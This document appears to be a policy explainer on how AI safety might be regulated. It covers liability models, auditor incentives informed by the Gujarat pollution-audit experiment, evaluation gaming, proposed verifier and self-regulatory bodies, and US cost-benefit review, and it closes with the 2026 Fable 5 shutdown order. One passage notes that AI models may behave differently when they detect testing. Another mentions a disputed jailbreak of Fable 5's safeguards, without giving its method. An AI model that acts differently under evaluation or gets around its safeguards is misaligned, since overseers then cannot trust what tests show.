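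In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares the problem to making restaurants inspect every ingredient while requiring nothing of their suppliers. According to the article, the model doesn't measure any existing law or show whether governments should use liability, audits or taxes.

The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois put duties on the general developer, and in this model a requirement on the general developer alone never reduces safety. The greater risk of reducing safety comes from modest rules for particular uses, such as medicine or hiring. The EU puts duties on both general developers and companies that apply AI to particular uses, but it has postponed many of the duties for high-risk uses.

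### A model in which the weak rule does no harm

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, also studies a general developer whose model other companies adapt, but finds no backfiring. Several companies, such as competing travel agencies, use the same model for customer service. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a canceled booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Each agency therefore has a level of safety that it wants to reach, and does whatever the general developer has left undone:

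agency's own safety work = target − general developer's contribution

If the developer has already reached the target, the agency does nothing more.

Suppose the target is 100 units, the developer contributes 40, and each agency adds 60. A legal minimum of 80 changes nothing, because the agencies would reach 100 anyway, even if the developer did less. With a minimum of 150, each agency adds more, and the developer contributes at least as much as before.

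The models differ in how the specialist responds to a less safe AI model and in when the companies agree on payment. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the specialist adds a fixed amount of safety to whatever it receives, so without a rule, any cut in the general developer's safety work makes the final product less safe. In Tsoy's, the agencies make up the difference. Laufer and colleagues also assume that the companies agree on the revenue split before the general developer does its safety work, so the developer keeps the same share even if it cuts that work. Tsoy assumes that they negotiate the fee afterwards, when the agencies will pay less for a less safe AI model because it leaves them more work to do.

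Tsoy's assumptions seem closer to a market where customers can see a model's quality and quickly switch to another. Those of Laufer and colleagues better fit a long partnership with fixed terms. A regulator could read the contracts to help judge which assumptions apply.

In Tsoy's model, a safety requirement that is too strict can stop companies from using AI. If a chatbot saves a travel agency $5 million but meeting the requirement costs $6 million, the agency will drop the chatbot and go back to answering the phone. A strict requirement on the developer of the general-purpose model can also drive it out of the market, and every agency would then lose access to the model. A fine for accidents raises safety spending but lowers profits, so it may slow adoption. A subsidy avoids that problem but requires public money.

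Tsoy finds a good case for subsidizing the general developer. Safety work on the underlying model helps every agency that uses it, but the developer receives only part of that benefit in fees. If one improvement would cost the developer $10 million and save each of 20 agencies $1 million, the agencies would be better off paying for it together. If the developer could collect only 40% of their savings, it would receive $8 million and would not do the work. The government could pay the missing $2 million and recover it through a tax on the agencies. The agencies themselves often spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's combined profit, because they compete for an advantage over each other.

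These results apply only to everyday failures. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risk and assumes that regulators enforce the rules perfectly. A travel agency that loses customers over its chatbot's bad advice has a reason to fix it, but it won't test whether the chatbot can help someone build a virus. For catastrophic risk, the case for placing a duty on the general developer is stronger than either model implies, because the specialist has neither the incentive nor the knowledge to make up for missing safeguards.

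### What experts prefer

In January and February 2025, the research organization RAND asked 24 US-based experts in AI technology and policy to assess 11 categories of legal and policy measures for preventing AI catastrophes. It questioned them in three rounds to see where their views settled, an approach called the Delphi method. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) describe the results in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*.

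| Experts' view | Measures |
|---|---|
| Most promising | Incentives to find and disclose risks; voluntary safety standards |
| Least promising | Mandatory audits; mandatory safety standards; government restrictions on who may do what |

The experts rated most categories as uncertain in both desirability and feasibility, and by the last round they had become more skeptical that most were feasible. They also thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures in the next five to ten years. Romanosky and colleagues suggest concentrating on steps that don't need federal action, including well-designed disclosure programs and legal protection for researchers who look for flaws.

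The experts judged whether a measure was feasible as well as desirable, so they were answering a different question from Shavell and Weitzman, whose arguments seem to imply the opposite ranking for catastrophes. Feasibility matters because a mandatory standard prevents no harm unless it becomes law. Politics has also changed since early 2025. The Illinois law, for example, includes mandatory audits, which the panel ranked near the bottom. The panel had only 24 members, and another group of experts could have ranked the measures differently.

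Supporters of strict rules disagree about whether to settle for weak ones in the meantime. The forum post *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?* argues that backing a law such as SB 53 has little downside for a safety group when no stronger bill is competing with it. A weak law might make a stronger one seem normal, or it might let politicians say they have already dealt with the problem. The post finds the evidence unclear on which effect is larger, if either exists. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the effect on safety also depends on whom the weak law covers. A modest duty on general developers can be a harmless first step, but the same duty on specialists alone could reduce safety until a stronger law arrives.

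## When can audits and standards be relied on to reduce harm?

An audit reduces harm only if the auditor tells the truth about something that matters to safety, and somebody acts on the report. Auditors often have a reason to keep quiet about flaws, because the company they check usually chooses and pays them. The earlier audit example does not account for this, since it is based on auditors reporting every flaw they find.

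Suppose that honestly reporting a client's failures would cost an audit firm $1 million in future profit from that client, while getting caught in a lie would cost it a license worth $10 million. Lying is then profitable unless the chance of getting caught is at least 10%. If the government repeats one audit in five, each repeat must have at least a 50% chance of exposing a false report to remove that profit. If a repeat has only a 25% chance, the government must repeat two audits in five. The government could also choose the auditor itself, so that an honest report wouldn't lose the firm a client.

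### An experiment with factory auditors

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested these remedies together in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting factories there had been required to hire an auditor to measure their pollution in three seasons of the year and report to the state regulator. An audit firm could not work for the same factory for more than three years in a row, and it could lose its certification for a false report. But factories paid about $480 on average for an audit, while a proper one cost about $800 at a typical textile factory. With fees that low, some auditors probably never took the measurements.

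The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. In 2009 the researchers randomly moved about half of them to a new system for two years:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to do the work properly.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
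- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter earned $700.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-tested a sample of factories under the old system, whose auditors weren't expecting it. The auditors had reported that 7% of these factories were over the legal limit for particles from boiler chimneys, but the re-tests found that 59% were. Most of the auditors' figures were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

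Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit under the old system and about 5% under the new one. Some audit firms working under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the factories in the new one. Better incentives made these firms more honest, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories in the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories, but the share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose. Honest reports seem to have changed behavior where the regulator was likely to punish. It threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases where a factory exceeded the limit more than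 tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where a factory exceeded it by less than 50%.

The estimated effect on pollution is less certain than the estimated effect on honesty. Part of it comes from a few extremely dirty factories under the old system, and capping their readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the reform's cost at $1,300 per factory and its benefit at $7,300, but their cost figure includes only part of what factories spent on cutting pollution.

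They also couldn't separate the effects of the four changes. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the changes probably depend on one another. Without re-tests, for instance, an auditor could take the higher fee without reporting accurately.

### How far this carries over to AI

The Illinois rules against financial ties between auditors and developers are useful, but a developer can still hire a different auditor the following year. Gujarat's written rules were also sensible, but auditors there still made up figures.

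The comparison with Gujarat is weakest where AI audits depend on judgment. In Gujarat, a second engineer could take a sample from the same pipe and compare it with a legal limit. An AI auditor's benchmark tests are also cheap and easy to repeat. But if an auditor judges that a developer's safeguards are adequate, a second expert may honestly disagree. The government would struggle to tell whether the first auditor was lenient or just optimistic, so repeat audits would catch fewer false reports.

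There are also only a few firms that can test a frontier model, and each needs time to learn a developer's systems. In the experiment, 42 audit firms served the factories in the first year, so the researchers could assign them at random. Where learning about a client is expensive, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for longer than a year. They add that auditors in a concentrated market may care more about their reputations, but that American experience suggests reputation isn't enough without government oversight.

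Both kinds of auditor can also see better behavior than usual during an audit. The factories' managers knew when the auditor was coming and could run the cleaning equipment that day. AI models sometimes behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, and repeating the same test won't reveal the difference.

### What standards save and what they cost

An audit can be repeated only if there is an agreed way to do it, which is one reason for having standards. Standards also save customers money. If 200 hospitals each spent $50,000 checking the security of the same model, they would spend $10 million in total. If they all trusted one $500,000 certificate instead, they would save $9.5 million. A shared test also spreads the cost of designing it over many models and lets customers compare developers, which would otherwise each publish results on the tests that suited them.

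A standard can also stay in use after it stops being useful. Once developers, auditors and customers have built their work around a test, replacing it is expensive for all of them, even if every new model passes it. Standards also take time to draft, and delays in finishing technical standards were one reason the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems.

Large companies can afford to send experts to the committees that write standards. There they can push for a weak standard that matches what they already do, or for one that is expensive to meet and hurts smaller rivals.

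Companies can also shop for a lenient certifier. Suppose a model deserves to fail, but each certifier has a 20% chance of passing it by mistake. A developer that tries three certifiers and reports only the best result has a 49% chance of a pass, or 67% with five certifiers. This happens even if every certifier is honest. If certifiers also compete for business, the lenient ones will win more of it.

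Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) note in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on the public ranking Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. They cite an earlier calculation that testing 20 versions raises the expected best score by about 50 points. Requiring companies to report every result to the regulator, including the bad ones, would remove most of this advantage.

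### When a secret test measures the wrong thing

Keeping test questions secret makes it harder for developers to train a model to pass. Dave and colleagues used a simulation to examine how well this works. Language models made the decisions for six simulated AI developers, their investors and a regulator, while fixed rules determined what consumers did. The researchers compared the published scores of the developers' models with how well each model met the needs of the consumers the test was most relevant to.

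Switching from public to secret tests narrowed the gap between scores and satisfaction on 10 of 13 tests but widened it on the other three, including those for clinical and legal reasoning. The secret versions measured a slightly different mix of skills. Suppose a model scores 80 on general reasoning and 60 on medical knowledge. A public test that gives medical knowledge 65% of the weight would score the model at 67, while a secret version that weights the two equally would score it at 70, even though the model is no more useful to a doctor.

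The researchers decided how the secret tests would differ, so the simulation can't show which real tests have this problem. It also measures customer satisfaction rather than protection against catastrophe. Still, a regulator that relies on secret tests needs someone independent to confirm that the tests measure the intended danger. When Dave and colleagues also let simulated developers pay the evaluator for extra attempts, the gap widened slightly in both pairs of runs with language models, but two pairs are too few to rely on.

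### Why developers may prefer paperwork to safety

Even an accurate audit may have little effect if a developer can satisfy customers and regulators with documents. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models a developer that sells an AI system to a business, such as a hospital. The developer decides how open to inspection the system will be and how much to spend on making it safer. The business then decides how closely to monitor it. "Proxy compliance" means the developer provides exactly the required openness and does less safety work than would be best for society.

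The developer meets the minimum because the hospital won't buy the system otherwise. It goes no further because extra documents cost money and make it easier to prove the developer at fault. Its safety work lowers the probability of an accident by

e = (F / k) × (H + Δ)

F is the penalty if someone proves the developer at fault, and k measures how quickly safety work becomes more expensive. H is the developer's exposure to the penalty through its own documents and the hospital's monitoring. Δ is the added exposure from independent audits, which the developer can't control.

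The next table converts Burnat and Davidson's example into dollars. An accident would cost $100 million, and the penalty is also $100 million. Without any safety work, the probability of an accident is 60%. In the first row, the hospital depends so heavily on the system that it can recover only a tenth of its losses when it has evidence of a fault. In the second row, it can switch more easily and recover half.

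| | Probability of accident | Expected harm | Spending on safety, documents and monitoring | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to switch, no independent audit | 37% | $37.2 million | $4.6 million | $41.8 million |
| Easier to switch, no independent audit | 27% | $27.2 million | $7.9 million | $35.1 million |
| Strong independent audits | 0% | $0 | $20 million | $20 million |

Hospitals that can't easily switch developers have less reason to monitor, because they can do little with what they find. The developer is then less likely to face a penalty, so it does less safety work. Independent audits restore the developer's incentive however hard it is to switch. In this example, audits have to raise exposure by about 0.42 to make the developer remove all the risk.

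Total cost falls because each extra dollar of safety work prevents more than a dollar of harm, and the hospital can also spend less on monitoring. Making it easier to switch generally has a more mixed effect, because hospitals then spend more on monitoring. The table leaves out the cost of the audits. Where switching is hard, the audits would be worthwhile if they cost less than about $22 million. Burnat and Davidson chose the numbers for illustration, and no real audit would reduce the risk to zero.

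The size of the penalty matters as much as the audit. With a penalty of $1 million, California's maximum per violation, the formula shows risk falling by only one percentage point, even when H + Δ equals 1. Burnat and Davidson warn that an audit done for show adds almost nothing to Δ. In Gujarat, the old audits produced many documents but little risk of punishment.

### Who would check the AI auditors?

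Two American proposals would give outsiders a larger role in judging frontier developers. The table compares them with the two systems in Gujarat. Nobody has settled the details of the second proposal, so its entries assume it would work like the financial regulator it is modelled on.

| | Who chooses the auditor? | Who pays? | Who checks the auditor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The factory | The factory | The regulator, but rarely in practice |
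| Gujarat, new system | Researchers, at random | A central fund | Engineering colleges, which repeat 20% of readings |
| FRONTIER Act | The developer, from licensed firms | The developer | The Commerce Department, which can order new assessments |
| Industry-funded regulator | The regulator uses its own staff | All developers, through fees | A government agency, if Congress gives one the job |

The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, calls its licensed verifiers independent verification organizations. The bill would require much more than the old system in Gujarat did. Verifiers would have to disclose their funding sources. They would also have to report at least every six months, sending each report to the government and the developer at the same time so that the developer couldn't hide an unfavorable one. The assessments would also cover models that developers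 use only internally.

But the developer would still choose and pay the verifier. The bill's section on verification doesn't stop a developer from replacing a strict verifier with a more lenient one, although later regulations might.

A verifier could lose its license if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. That is a serious penalty, but catastrophes are too rare to reveal many bad assessments, so the government would have to find them by repeating the work. The bill allows the government to order a new assessment at any time, but doesn't require a minimum number or say that a different verifier must do it. If five developers each received two reports a year, repeating a fifth of them would add only two assessments a year.

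Fathom, an organization that promotes this approach, wants a competitive market of verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes". The bill makes them accountable mainly through their licenses. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, so a verifier that was only careless would owe them nothing. Immunity might attract more firms, since no insurer could cover a catastrophe, but it also removes a reason to be careful. Competition also has drawbacks. In Gujarat, it drove the price of an audit below the cost of doing the work.

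King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, prefers licensed verifiers to detailed technical standards in law because verifiers can adapt as AI changes. Licensing them would avoid much of the slow drafting and the lock-in to outdated rules, and under the bill a verifier whose methods had become obsolete would lose its license. But verifiers that use different methods are harder to compare, so leniency is harder to spot. The bill also calls for government minimum requirements for assessments, which could limit those differences.

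Some critics think the checks would already be too heavy. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that industry complained about the "aggressive auditing regime" in an earlier draft bill with similar verifiers. The FRONTIER Act's penalties could be much larger than California's, because each day of a continuing violation can bring another fine of up to $1 million. In the hospital example, fines for a 100-day violation could equal the harm.

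### A FINRA for AI

The other proposal copies the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body, funded by its members' fees, that oversees American broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for their customers or themselves. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a version for AI in the summer of 2026. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) report in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea, while Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told President Trump that a national AI regulator was a mistake. Bloomberg reported in July that the administration was considering such a body, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

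Pooled fees would solve part of the problem Gujarat had. If the law made membership compulsory, a developer couldn't take its money elsewhere after a bad report. The body could also hire its own testers, so developers wouldn't choose who audits them.

The conflict of interest would then move from the individual auditor to the whole body. FINRA has thousands of members, so it can anger one without much risk. An AI regulator might depend on five developers for most of its budget, and all five might want weaker tests and standards that keep out competitors. A fee set by law would protect the budget, but someone outside the industry would still have to approve the standards and review the body's decisions.

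In finance, FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, enforces securities laws passed by Congress, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees its work. Ramzanali and Lenhart point out that AI has no comparable body of law or expert agency. They quote Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, who says that self-regulation can be only a small part of a wider system. Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, doubts that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with SEC oversight, and expects an AI version without such an agency to be weaker.

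The two proposals could be combined. A public agency could collect fees from all the large developers, assign each one a licensed verifier for several years, and pay the verifiers directly. This would be close to Gujarat's new system and would give verifiers time to learn how a developer's models and procedures work. The government would also need its own testers to repeat some of the work, because two or three private verifiers might be reluctant to criticize one another. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, already evaluates frontier models in partnership with developers. It would need stable leadership to take on this role, but Lau and colleagues report that its director left in July after three months in the job.

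## Does cost-benefit analysis change what governments decide?

Cost-benefit analysis can improve an AI safety rule only if officials have to carry it out and somebody acts on the result. In the United States, a presidential order requires it for many federal agency rules. But the order does not cover the main American measures on frontier AI, which are state laws, a voluntary framework and an unpublished letter.

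### When a federal agency must do the analysis

In 1981 President Reagan told agencies to regulate only if a rule's benefits outweighed its costs. President Clinton replaced Reagan's order in 1993 with Executive Order 12866, *Regulatory Planning and Review* (Federal Register, 1993), which is still in force. It requires agencies to compare the alternatives, including not regulating, and to regulate only if they conclude that the benefits "justify" the costs. This test is looser than Reagan's and leaves room for benefits that nobody can express in dollars, which the order describes as "essential to consider".

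Before publishing a significant rule, an agency must send it to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a White House office of roughly 50 people. A rule is significant if it affects the economy by at least $100 million a year, or if it raises new legal or policy questions, as a frontier AI rule almost certainly would. Every significant rule needs some assessment of costs and benefits. For rules with the largest economic effects, the agency must also quantify the costs and benefits as far as possible and compare the rule with alternatives, according to the Center for Effective Government. OIRA then has 90 days to review the rule and can take 30 more.

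Whether an AI rule reaches $100 million may depend on how much it delays model releases. If five developers each spent $4.6 million a year on testing and audits, the total would be $23 million a year. If the rule also delayed one model from each developer by a day, users would lose another $100 million, at the $20 million per model per day assumed in the audit example.

Circular A-4 is the guidance on how agencies should do the analysis, including which discount rates to use. The Biden administration rewrote it in 2023, and the Trump administration brought back the 2003 version in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. The return to the 2003 version replaced a 2% discount rate with rates of 3% and 7%. A $1 billion loss fifty years from now counts as about $372 million today at 2%, but only $34 million at 7%. The change matters much less for an AI accident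 that might happen soon.

Economists disagree about which version was better. EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* says experts widely support the 2% rate, and reports a legal objection to how President Trump revoked it. But *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* (2025) reports that most of the peer reviewers the government consulted in 2023 thought the new approach to discounting was a mistake.

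The table shows what has changed since the middle of 2024.

| | Mid-2024 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly effect that triggers the fullest analysis | $200 million | $100 million |
| Discount rates | 2% | 3% and 7% |
| Independent agencies, such as the telecoms regulator | Outside OIRA review | Inside it |
| Limit on the cost of new rules | None | Ten repeals for each new rule, and a yearly cost allowance for each agency |
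| Unclear laws | Courts had long deferred to the agency's reading | Courts decide for themselves |

President Biden raised the threshold to $200 million in a 2023 order, which President Trump revoked on his first day back in office (Ballotpedia, *Executive Order 14094*). A February 2025 order amended Executive Order 12866 to bring independent agencies into the process (White House, *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215*, 2025). In May 2025, OIRA finished reviewing a rule from the telecoms regulator for the first time since 1982.

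### Ten old rules for every new one

A January 2025 order, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (Federal Register, 2025), sets the limit on costs. For each new rule, an agency must identify at least ten existing rules to repeal, and the savings must cover the new rule's cost.

This calculation leaves out benefits. In the earlier audit example, the audits cost developers $200 million a year and prevented $500 million of expected harm. To introduce that rule, an agency would have to find $200 million of savings elsewhere, and the $500 million would not count toward them. If the rule already existed, repealing it would count as a $200 million saving, even though society would lose $300 million on balance. Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi (2026) say in *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* that the order effectively replaces the comparison of costs and benefits with a comparison of costs and savings.

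The order exempts rules on national security, and the White House can exempt others. An AI rule that the government presented as a defense against cyberattacks might therefore avoid the limit. A rule that Congress required might also avoid it.

Repealing a rule has also become easier. An October 2025 memo set review periods of 28 days for deregulatory rules and 14 days for repeals of rules that are unlawful on their face. It told agencies to repeal these unlawful rules without first seeking public comment, according to National Law Review's *Trump Administration Issues New Guidance to Boost Deregulatory Initiatives* (2025). Fraas and colleagues add that the memo dropped the requirement for economic analysis. Repeals now make up much of the government's rulemaking. Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Regulatory Costberg is melting* (2026) counts 345 planned rules with effects of at least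 $100 million, up from 243 a year earlier, and attributes the increase to deregulation.

### Could the analysis stop a frontier AI rule?

In 2024 a researcher read the literature, talked to a few lawyers, and concluded that cost-benefit analysis probably couldn't change what governments decide. The researcher called this understanding of the subject "rickety" because most of the judgments rested on two to four sources and some on only one.

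Agencies withdraw about 6% of rules during OIRA's review, and OIRA formally returns fewer than 1%. Withdrawals were more common in 2025. Ballotpedia's *Completed OIRA review of federal administrative agency rules* appears to list 86 withdrawals among 450 reviews that year, including 71 in January, when the presidency changed hands. The rate in the other eleven months was about 4%.

These rates only roughly measure the influence of economic analysis. Agencies withdraw some rules for political reasons, which makes the analysis look more influential than it is. But an agency that expects the analysis to go against a rule may weaken the rule or never propose it, and the rates miss those cases.

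Many analyses are too incomplete to influence decisions. Cecot and Hahn (2020) examined 167 rules with large economic effects from 2015 to 2018 and found that only 37 (22%) quantified at least some costs and some benefits. Agencies often write the analysis after they have chosen the rule. OIRA can ask for improvements, but it can't easily hold up something the president wants. Bridget Dooling, who used to work there, says staff call it "getting rolled" when politics overrides their objections.

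Research on whether analysis changes the final rule reaches a similar conclusion. Hahn and Tetlock reviewed the evidence in 2008 and concluded that economic analysis had had little impact. Ellig and colleagues (2012) report that analysis rarely dictates a decision, occasionally affects an important part of one, and more often has smaller effects. Public comments may have more influence. When the Government Accountability Office looked at 51 rules in 2012, it found that agencies had changed the text of 31, most often because of comments. Some of those comments may have drawn on the published analysis, so the two influences are hard to separate.

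Cost-benefit analysis seems to matter most for narrow technical choices. An agency deciding whether auditors should have 10 or 30 days to examine a model could estimate the cost of each extra day and ask what more auditors would find. It would learn much less from an analysis of a general duty to manage catastrophic risk.

Courts provide another check, since opponents challenge most major rules. Judges normally strike down about 30% of the rules they review, though by one count the first Trump administration had lost nearly 90% of its cases by July 2019. Most of these disputes are about procedure or legal authority. When judges examine the economics, they ask whether the agency's choices were "arbitrary" or "capricious", so the agency must usually give a sensible reason for each choice. In 2013 a federal appeals court rejected a complaint that a financial regulator had put no figure on the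 benefit of preventing crises, ruling that "the law does not require agencies to measure the immeasurable." Sunstein, who once ran OIRA, thinks courts could uphold a $600 million rule against financial crises without even a break-even analysis. An AI agency could presumably defend an unmeasured benefit from preventing a catastrophe in the same way.

The 2024 conclusion about the analysis itself still looks right, but other obstacles have grown. The researcher wrote under an administration that was willing to regulate, and warned that a cost limit under President Trump could constrain rules more than OIRA's economic review. That limit now exists, but it may have less effect than it sounds. When the Government Accountability Office asked five agencies about a similar policy in Trump's first term, three said they had not needed to postpone any planned rules. The courts may be a bigger obstacle.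 In June 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws, and no federal law clearly gives an agency power over frontier models. A court could therefore strike down a rule on audits without considering its costs and benefits.

### Laws, agreements and letters

Executive Order 12866 applies to federal agencies, not legislatures. California's privacy regulator had to commission a long economic assessment because it is an agency and its rules were expensive. The state's frontier AI law came from the legislature, and the Assembly committee's analysis did not estimate what developers would pay. The European Commission also proposed its AI Omnibus without a full impact assessment. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, OIRA would normally review the Commerce Department's regulations under it, but Congress would already have made the biggest choices, such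 as which developers need a licensed verifier.

Voluntary frameworks are also exempt from the cost-benefit requirement, because Executive Order 12866 covers only statements that an agency intends to have the force of law. The White House order of June 2026, which set up the review of new frontier models, says the country should avoid "overly burdensome regulation" but contains no estimate of costs or benefits. The government hasn't published the framework that followed, so any analysis behind it isn't public either. De Mooy (2026) argues in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that officials could publish the thresholds that trigger a review and keep their test methods classified, as they have done with export rules for encryption. Publishing the thresholds would let outsiders estimate how many models the framework covers and how long developers wait.

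Costs did influence that order, but through lobbying. Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that President Trump postponed an earlier draft in May after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, his former AI adviser, objected, and that Trump said he didn't want a "blocker" on America's lead over China. Previous drafts gave the government 90 days with each model, and the final order gives it up to 30. According to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*, Sacks called the change "a game changer" because developers could now comply without delaying releases.

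Cutting 60 days of review would save users $1.2 billion per model at the audit example's rate, if each day of review delayed a release by a day. But a 30-day review may cost users almost nothing if developers can share a model with government testers while they finish their own tests, as Sacks suggests. The benefit of the other 60 days would depend on what government testers could find in 90 days but not in 30. The White House published no estimate of that benefit or of the cost to users.

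### The order to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thinks the letter was probably an "is informed" letter, which lets the department require an export license immediately, without asking for public comments. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

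A letter like this avoids the usual checks in two ways. Executive Order 12866 covers rules on exporting non-defense goods and services only if they apply generally, and this letter went to one company. The U.S. Code also exempts most export-control decisions from the usual public-comment requirements and from the usual court review, including the test for arbitrary decisions.

The government does not appear to have published any economic analysis of the shutdown, though officials may have weighed the costs in private. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the government did not release the order, its reasons or its legal basis. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* adds that nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, where agencies publish their rules.

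Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days. If this cost users $20 million a day, an invented figure, they would have lost $380 million in total. An ordinary rule that caused a loss that large would have required a full analysis. To break even, the shutdown would have had to reduce the probability of a $10 trillion catastrophe by about 1 in 26,000.

How much the order helped depends on the baseline, which the two sides disputed. Sacks said someone had found a way around the model's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic replied that the method exposed only minor flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. If Anthropic was right, criminals could have used another model, and the shutdown prevented very little. Lau and colleagues report that Anthropic added a safeguard against the method before access returned, so the order may still have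 brought some benefit.

An analysis would also have had to count the effects abroad. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* warns that overly strict controls push foreign buyers toward other suppliers and encourage other countries to develop alternatives. The lost sales would leave American companies with less money for their next products. These losses could continue long after the models became available again, because a bank in Paris, for example, might hesitate to depend on any American model.

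Governments sometimes have to act before anyone can do a long study, and a 90-day review would have made no sense if officials believed that hackers were about to use the model. But urgency doesn't explain why they published nothing afterwards. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* notes that the department explains many of its other export restrictions in public, but settled this one in private and left the next company with no clear guidance.

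### Does the method favor what is easy to count?

Critics say cost-benefit analysis gives too much weight to costs, because companies can document their expenses but nobody can document the disasters that a rule prevented. Numbers also tend to make more of an impression than descriptions in words. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency issued a rule on air pollution from gas turbines that stated companies' costs and savings in dollars but described the effects on health only in words. Fraas and colleagues expect such omissions to make health less prominent in decisions. California's assessment of its automated-decision rules likewise measured the costs but none of the benefits.

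Fraas and colleagues nevertheless support the method and blame the agency for abandoning it. The agency had put a value on health benefits for 30 years, and stopped because the estimates were uncertain. Cost estimates are uncertain too, so dropping only the benefits biases the result.

For catastrophic AI risk, cost-benefit analysis can favor regulation as easily as oppose it. If the possible loss is $10 trillion, an official who guesses that a rule cuts the risk by 1 in 10,000 would count $1 billion in benefits, which exceeds almost any estimate of paperwork costs. A researcher who studied frontier AI rules in 2024 initially worried that the method overstated the cost of slowing innovation, but came to doubt that it did.

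Defenders of cost-benefit analysis make a stronger case when they argue that publishing an analysis exposes its mistakes. During Trump's first term, officials who wanted looser fuel rules predicted that cheaper cars would lead to fewer cars on the road, and therefore fewer deaths. Economists noticed that this contradicted basic supply and demand, which they could do only because the government had to show its calculations. The California Department of Finance likewise could question the implausible swings in investment forecast in the state's privacy assessment.

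An analysis that officials write to justify a decision they have already made is still useful for this purpose, though less so if the same people write and check it. OIRA is supposed to both judge the quality of the economic analysis and advance the president's priorities. Fraas and colleagues acknowledge that administrations of both parties have issued favored rules without adequate analysis. They suggest that Congress have one of its own agencies, such as the Congressional Budget Office, estimate the effects of major rules and repeals. To cover a case like the order to Anthropic, Congress would also have to extend these estimates to orders aimed at a single company and require the Commerce Department to hand over its reasons.
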